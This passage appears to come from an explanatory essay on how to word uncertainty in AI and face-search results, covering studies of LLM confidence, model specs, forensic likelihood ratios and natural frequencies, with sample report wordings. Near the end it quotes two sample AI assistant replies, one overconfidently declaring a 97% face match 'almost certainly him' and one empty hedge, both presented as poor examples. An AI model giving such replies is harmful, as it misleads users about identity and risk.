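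The researchers then measured how well each set of confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
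| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations included very little of it. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly. Participants who expected a model to do as well as it would on an ordinary mix of exam questions would have guessed too high. That doesn't explain the gap in AUC, because raising every estimate by the same amount would leave AUC unchanged.

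In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and also varied the length of the explanations. Participants trusted the unsure answers least and the sure ones most. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is B", which isn't a meaningful difference. A search agent that adds three paragraphs of reasoning to a false find could therefore make the find more convincing without helping the user check it.

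Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as ratings for "I am not sure" when the token probability was low. In this subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that a model is probably wrong is useful only to people who can act on it, such as a lawyer who can open the cited page or an investigator who can look for other evidence.

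The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. Also, if a model's wording matches its confidence, any flaw in that confidence carries over to the wording. If an agent's 99% confidence is calibrated for single pages, "I am sure" would match that figure but badly mislead someone reading the result of a 10,000-page search.

### What developers ask of their models

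Developers have begun to put such expectations in writing. OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". One of the spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

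Earlier versions were more specific on some points. The February 2025 version listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest instructions in the document, and conversational context can override them. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That clarification is relevant to questions like the one about Green Fields Co., where the user assumes that a financing round took place.

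Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also calls for calibrated confidence. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the October Spec on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Newsroom America's account suggests that the section is mainly meant to help models understand what users intend and prefer, which is a different problem from working out whether a search result is right.

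A general duty to be honest about uncertainty doesn't specify how to calculate it. An agent could report 99% confidence in a page because that figure is calibrated for single pages, and judging from the answer alone, it would appear to comply with the duty. The developer of a search agent has to add specific requirements, such as counting the candidates and allowing for the possibility that none is right.

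Written standards also describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what a model does. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure the difference. A company that relies on a model for searches would still need to run its own test, using its own documents and some queries that have no right answer.

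## How to word the result

Suppose a police search of a million photographs returns one candidate. As in the earlier example, the false match rate is one in a million, the hit rate is 90%, and the right person is in the pool half the time, so there is a 45% chance that the candidate is the right person. The police could word this result in at least six ways without writing anything false.

| Form | Wording |
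|---|---|
| Percentage | There is a 45% chance that this is the right person. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 100 such hits, about 45 are right. |
| Likelihood ratio | A photograph of the right person is 900,000 times more likely to reach the threshold than a photograph of somebody else. |
| Verbal scale | The comparison provides very strong support for a match. |
| Expected chance matches | A search of this size returns one wrong person on average. |
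| No number | Possible match. Investigative lead only. |

The wording follows a scale based on the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) and reproduced in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025). A likelihood ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak" support, up to 100 is "moderate", up to 1,000 "moderately strong", up to 10,000 "strong", up to a million "very strong", and above that "extremely strong".

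"Very strong support" correctly describes one comparison with a ratio of 900,000, but it leaves out the other 999,999 comparisons. A detective who read only that phrase would probably not realize that the candidate is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Counts and percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested whether people reason better with counts than with percentages. One problem was about routine mammograms. In the percentage version, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of them and for 9.6% of the women without cancer. In the count version, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 8 of them and for 95 of the 990 women without cancer.

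Either way, a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. But a reader given the counts only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95, while a reader given the percentages has to do two multiplications first. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They come from following one group of people through the test, so the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked on 15 such problems, each in two versions given a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. In versions that required less arithmetic, the figures were 28% and 50%. Doctors given counts also reached the right answer 46% of the time in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

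Pooled results are less impressive. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) described a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research. In the version published in 2017, 24% of answers were right with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, as *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found among 342 college students that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

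Counts help, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong when they have to work it out themselves. A search tool can do the calculation and report that "of 100 such hits, about 45 are right", so the reader only has to understand a proportion.

These experiments tested how people calculate, so they can't show whether that sentence works better than "a 45% chance". It does have one practical advantage, which is to make clear that the number is about how often hits are right. A reader could mistake a bare "45%" beside a photograph for a similarity score and think the faces are 45% alike.

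Counts are less convenient when more evidence arrives. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese raise this concern about successive medical tests in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. If an investigator later finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds of 45 to 55 become 450 to 55, a probability of 89%. The investigator can do this calculation only if somebody reports the new evidence as a likelihood ratio.

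### Match probabilities, likelihood ratios and words

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, asked 541 American adults to judge a fictional sexual assault case. Participants first read that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and then that it had linked the suspect to the scene through DNA or a shoeprint. Some read the expert's estimate of the probability that a random person or shoe would match, either 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Others read a likelihood ratio of 100 or a million, or the phrase "moderate support" or "very strong support".

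The participants then judged whether several statements were correct interpretations of the testimony. Two statements swapped the conditional probabilities, for example by turning a 1 in 100 chance of a random match into a 1 in 100 chance that the DNA came from someone else. Among participants who read a likelihood ratio, 86% judged at least one of these two statements correct, compared with 78% of those who read a match probability and 26% of those who read only words. On average, participants rated their understanding at 6 out of 7.

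This result may overstate the case for words, because participants tended to accept whichever false statement sounded most like the expert, and no statement with numbers in it sounds like "very strong support". In another experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, 84% of people who had read verbal testimony failed to spot a swapped statement, compared with 93% for likelihood ratios and 74% for match probabilities. People make the mistake much less often when nobody suggests it to them. When mock jurors had to give their own probability of guilt, only 8% of those who heard a likelihood ratio of 25 gave the answer that the swap would produce, compared with 2% of those who heard the equivalent match probability.

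The wording should also lead people to give stronger evidence more weight. Researchers measure that weight by dividing a participant's odds after the evidence by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the participant effectively used. Thompson and Newman's participants gave more weight to the stronger DNA evidence in every format. With shoeprints, they did so only when they read match probabilities. The average weight in that format was 1.7 for the weaker evidence and 11.1 for the stronger.

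However, some people mistake a higher chance of a random match for stronger evidence. In one experiment in *Perceived strength of forensic scientists reporting statements about source conclusions*, 18% of those who compared a 1 in 100,000 chance with a 1 in 10 million chance thought the first was stronger evidence.

A bigger problem with all the formats is that people give large numbers far too little weight. Across the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a stated ratio of a million often had the median effect of a ratio below 10. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which a ratio of 495,000 moved people no more than a ratio of 450. Morrison and colleagues suspect that readers sort ratios into "low" and "high", with the boundary between 100 and 450.

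In a large search, the difference between two high ratios can change the conclusion. If a candidate's prior odds are one to a million, a ratio of 450 gives a probability of about 0.05%, and a ratio of 495,000 gives 33%.

Some of this caution is reasonable. A juror who thinks the laboratory has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a match shouldn't treat a reported match as more than about 100 times likelier if the suspect is the source than if he isn't. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was. When participants answered on a scale with tenfold steps, the weight they gave to DNA was consistent with those estimates, though they still undervalued shoeprints. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), who tested how people weigh a DNA match against a suspect's alibi, point out that a likelihood ratio doesn't reflect the possibility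 that samples were contaminated or mislabelled. Readers have to guess how likely such errors are unless the expert includes them in the ratio.

Explaining what the number means hardly helps. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert giving a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation of what it meant. Among those who didn't start from even odds, 3% updated their odds by the stated ratio after an explanation and 0.7% did so without one. With an explanation, 13% gave answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% without one, a difference too small to show that the explanation had helped.

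Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't yet show which format is best. But it does show that very few people multiply prior odds by a likelihood ratio, even after someone explains how. If developers want users of a search tool to know the posterior probability, the tool has to calculate it.

### "Weak support" read backwards

Verbal scales also cause a problem when the evidence is weak. If somebody thinks a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty, and an expert then reports evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the probability should rise to 82%. But when Martire and colleagues had the expert call such evidence "weak or limited" support for guilt, the typical participant became less convinced of guilt than before.

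In a follow-up experiment with 404 participants, 64% of those who read the verbal phrase alone changed their view in the wrong direction. The share was 32% among those who also saw the whole scale with its numerical ranges, 38% among those who saw a mark on a line, and 13% among those who read a number. People may take "weak support" as a hint that the expert looked for something better and didn't find it. Participants didn't make the same mistake when the weak evidence favoured innocence.

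A search tool that labels a candidate a "weak match" could therefore lead an investigator to discard someone who is more likely to be the right person than before the search. The label should give the direction of the change, as in "this makes him somewhat more likely to be the right person than he was before the search".

### Leaving the number out, or counting only chance matches

A label such as "investigative lead only" gives readers no number to misread, but it gives every lead the same status, including the much weaker ones that appear only after somebody lowers the threshold. Readers without a number will also guess one, perhaps from the fact that police thought the result worth sending.

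The expected number of chance matches is useful because it accounts for the size of the pool, but on its own it can make people too sceptical. Thompson and Newman cite work by Koehler and colleagues in which people gave a DNA match much less weight when the wording made it easy to imagine somebody else matching. Nearly half of Thompson and Newman's own participants agreed that the evidence had little value because many other people could have left it. A detective who is told only that "a search of this size returns one wrong person on average" might discard a lead with a 45% chance of being right.

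### Who should supply the prior?

Nobody can calculate the 45% without a presence probability, and experts disagree about whether the person reporting a result should choose one.

Under ENFSI's guideline, the expert reports only the likelihood ratio. To give a posterior probability, an expert who has compared two photographs would have to make assumptions about evidence they don't know, such as the alibi or the phone records. In court, the jury weighs that other evidence. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) write in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that experts should not comment on whether the prosecution's or the defence's account is true.

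A reader who mistakes a ratio of 900,000 for the posterior odds will conclude that the candidate is 99.9999% likely to be right, when the probability is 45%. A juror can hear the rest of the evidence before deciding, but an officer who receives a search result by email may act on it the same day.

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that even the ratio isn't neutral. People can use Bayes' rule to update their own beliefs with their own likelihood ratio, but the rule gives them no reason to adopt somebody else's. The ratio depends on who else might have left the evidence and how plausible each of them is. In the earlier DNA example, an unrelated man had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching and the suspect's brother had a 1 in 1,000 chance. If a juror thinks there is a 1% chance that the brother did it, assuming the suspect is innocent, the ratio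 falls from 1.1 million to about 92,000. The juror and the expert could agree on every laboratory result and still have ratios that differ by a factor of 12.

Lund and Iyer want experts who report a ratio to show the range of values that reasonable assumptions would give. Gittelson and colleagues call Lund and Iyer's objection a straw man, saying nobody expects jurors to adopt the expert's ratio. Jurors hear the expert's explanation and the cross-examination, they say, and may then accept, reject or change the ratio. They add that experts already discuss their assumptions in court.

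The two sides agree that a ratio should come with its assumptions, and mostly disagree about whether courts already get them. Lund and Iyer's case is stronger outside court, because people who read the result in an app or a forwarded email can't cross-examine anyone about it. The message itself has to include anything they need to know about the assumptions.

Others would report the posterior too. Meester and Sjerps, who reconciled the two sides of the DNA database dispute, argued in 2004 that reports should show the effect of the prior odds next to the likelihood ratio. For the search of a million people, that would mean giving separate posteriors for a low, a medium and a high presence probability. Readers would then have the posterior they want and see how much it depends on the assumed presence probability.

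They may still pick whichever figure suits them. Showing the arithmetic doesn't solve the problem either, because mock jurors who received a chart for converting priors into posteriors committed the prosecutor's fallacy about as often as those who didn't (9% and 8%). A posterior can also lead to double counting. If the tool has already lowered a candidate's prior because he lives 300 miles away, a detective who discounts him again for the same reason will end up with too low a probability. The report should therefore list the evidence used to calculate the figure.

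The choice of prior matters much less in a small pool. With 1,000 candidates and the same error rates, the operator can report "at least 99%" for any presence probability from 10% to 90%.

Stewart and Kukucka's cautious option, hiding the score and shuffling the list, suits the reviewer who compares the faces. But the investigator who decides what to do next needs both the reviewer's opinion and the probability from the search. An agency can give the reviewer only the photographs, then send the investigator the full report once the reviewer has recorded a decision.

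### Writing the report

Someone writing up a search result should work through six points.

1. **What the number measures.** If it is a similarity score, write "similarity score" and leave off the percent sign.
2. **The pool searched.** Give its size and who is in it, and mention any earlier searches that returned nobody.
3. **The chance matches expected.** Multiply the size of the pool by the false match rate at the candidate's score, measured on images of similar quality.
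4. **Whether the right answer may be absent.** Estimate how often it is in the pool, from past searches if possible.
5. **The probability that the match is right.** State the assumptions behind it. If the result changes a lot under other reasonable assumptions, give a range. If an input is missing, name it and explain that no probability is available.
6. **Independent evidence.** Name something that could confirm or rule out the candidate without relying on the resemblance that the search used.

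The conclusion should come first, even though it came last in the work. Readers often copy only one sentence, so the opening sentence has to be accurate on its own.

### A face match with the inputs unknown

In the Dillon case, the investigating officer recorded the search result as "a 93% match on facial features", which leaves out all six points.

The sergeant who reported the match could have written this instead, if Dillon's account of the image is right:

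> A face search has produced a possible lead, not an identification, and I can't say how likely it is that this is the right man. The software gave him a similarity score of 93 on its own scale, which does not mean there is a 93% chance that he is the man in the video. I don't yet know how many photographs it searched, how many other people scored about as high, or how often strangers score 93. The man in the video may not be in the database at all. The image we searched with was low in resolution, and the face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. I'm asking you not to put him in a photo lineup or apply for a warrant because of this result. The restaurant's order and payment records may show who the customer was without a face comparison. I am requesting the full candidate list and the missing figures.

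The message tells the officer what to do next without giving a probability. It mentions the score because the officer would probably see it on a printout anyway. Explanations of statistics have helped little in experiments, so the request not to use the lineup or apply for a warrant probably matters more than the sentence about what 93 means.

"I don't know" should also be a last resort. The sergeant could have counted the candidates on the screen and asked the system's operator how many images it held. A message full of unknowns is acceptable on the day of the search, but not seven months later, when the officer applied for the warrant.

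### A search with the inputs known

For the search of a million people, a developer might be tempted to subtract the false match rate from 100% and print this:

> Match found. Confidence: 99.9999%.

The figure is the share of wrong candidates that fall below the threshold. To report the probability that the match is right, the developer can start from counts. Of 1,000 searches like this one, about 368 return exactly one candidate. That candidate is right in about 166 of them and wrong in about 202, which gives the 45%. The tool could then print:

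> One candidate reached the threshold, but is slightly more likely to be the wrong person than the right one. About 45 of 100 results like this are right. We compared your photograph with 1,000,000 people. A search of this size returns about one wrong person on average, and the person you want may not be in the database. Our estimate assumes that half of the people you search for are in the database. If only one in ten is, about 9 of 100 such results are right, and if nine in ten are, about 81 are right. The estimate uses only the face search, so we recommend looking for evidence unrelated to appearance, such as phone, payment or travel records, before you act on it.

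The developer should print the estimate of 45 in 100 only for photographs like those in its tests. If blur doubles the false match rate and the hit rate stays the same, about 29 of 100 results are right. When the software detects an image outside the tested range, it should replace the estimate with a sentence explaining why it can't give one.

An operator with better records could also replace the assumed presence probability of one half with its own figure. The plausible range would then be narrower, so the paragraph about other presence probabilities would be shorter.

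### "The app says 97%, is it him?"

A user who puts this question to an AI assistant has given it almost nothing to work with. One bad reply accepts the number:

> Yes, 97% is a very strong match, so it's almost certainly him.

Another avoids the mistake by telling the user nothing:

> Facial recognition can be wrong, and its accuracy depends on many factors. I can't verify anyone's identity. Any result calls for caution, and you may want to consult a qualified professional.

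The assistant could send the second reply unchanged if the app had shown 3%, or had compared only two passport photographs. The reader therefore learns nothing from it about this particular search, even though every sentence in it is true and it would arguably satisfy a developer's rule about being honest about uncertainty. A writer can test any hedge the same way, by checking whether it would be equally true of every search.

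A useful reply can be just as short:

> I can't tell from that number. It's probably the app's score for how alike the faces are, not the chance that it's him. Did it compare your photo with one picture of him, or search through lots of people? If it searched, a stranger could easily score that high. Either way, it would help to check something that doesn't depend on his face, like whether he was there that day.

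The assistant doesn't give its own probability because it would have to invent the base rate, which GPT-4 did badly in Rodman and colleagues' test. It keeps the reply short because long explanations made participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trust an answer more without helping them spot errors.

The assistant's next reply should depend on the answer to the question in the middle. If the app compared two photographs, the assistant can suggest looking up the false match rate that the developer publishes for a score of 97. If the app searched the web, the assistant should explain that the man may not be in the results and that the app may have returned the stranger who looks most like him.
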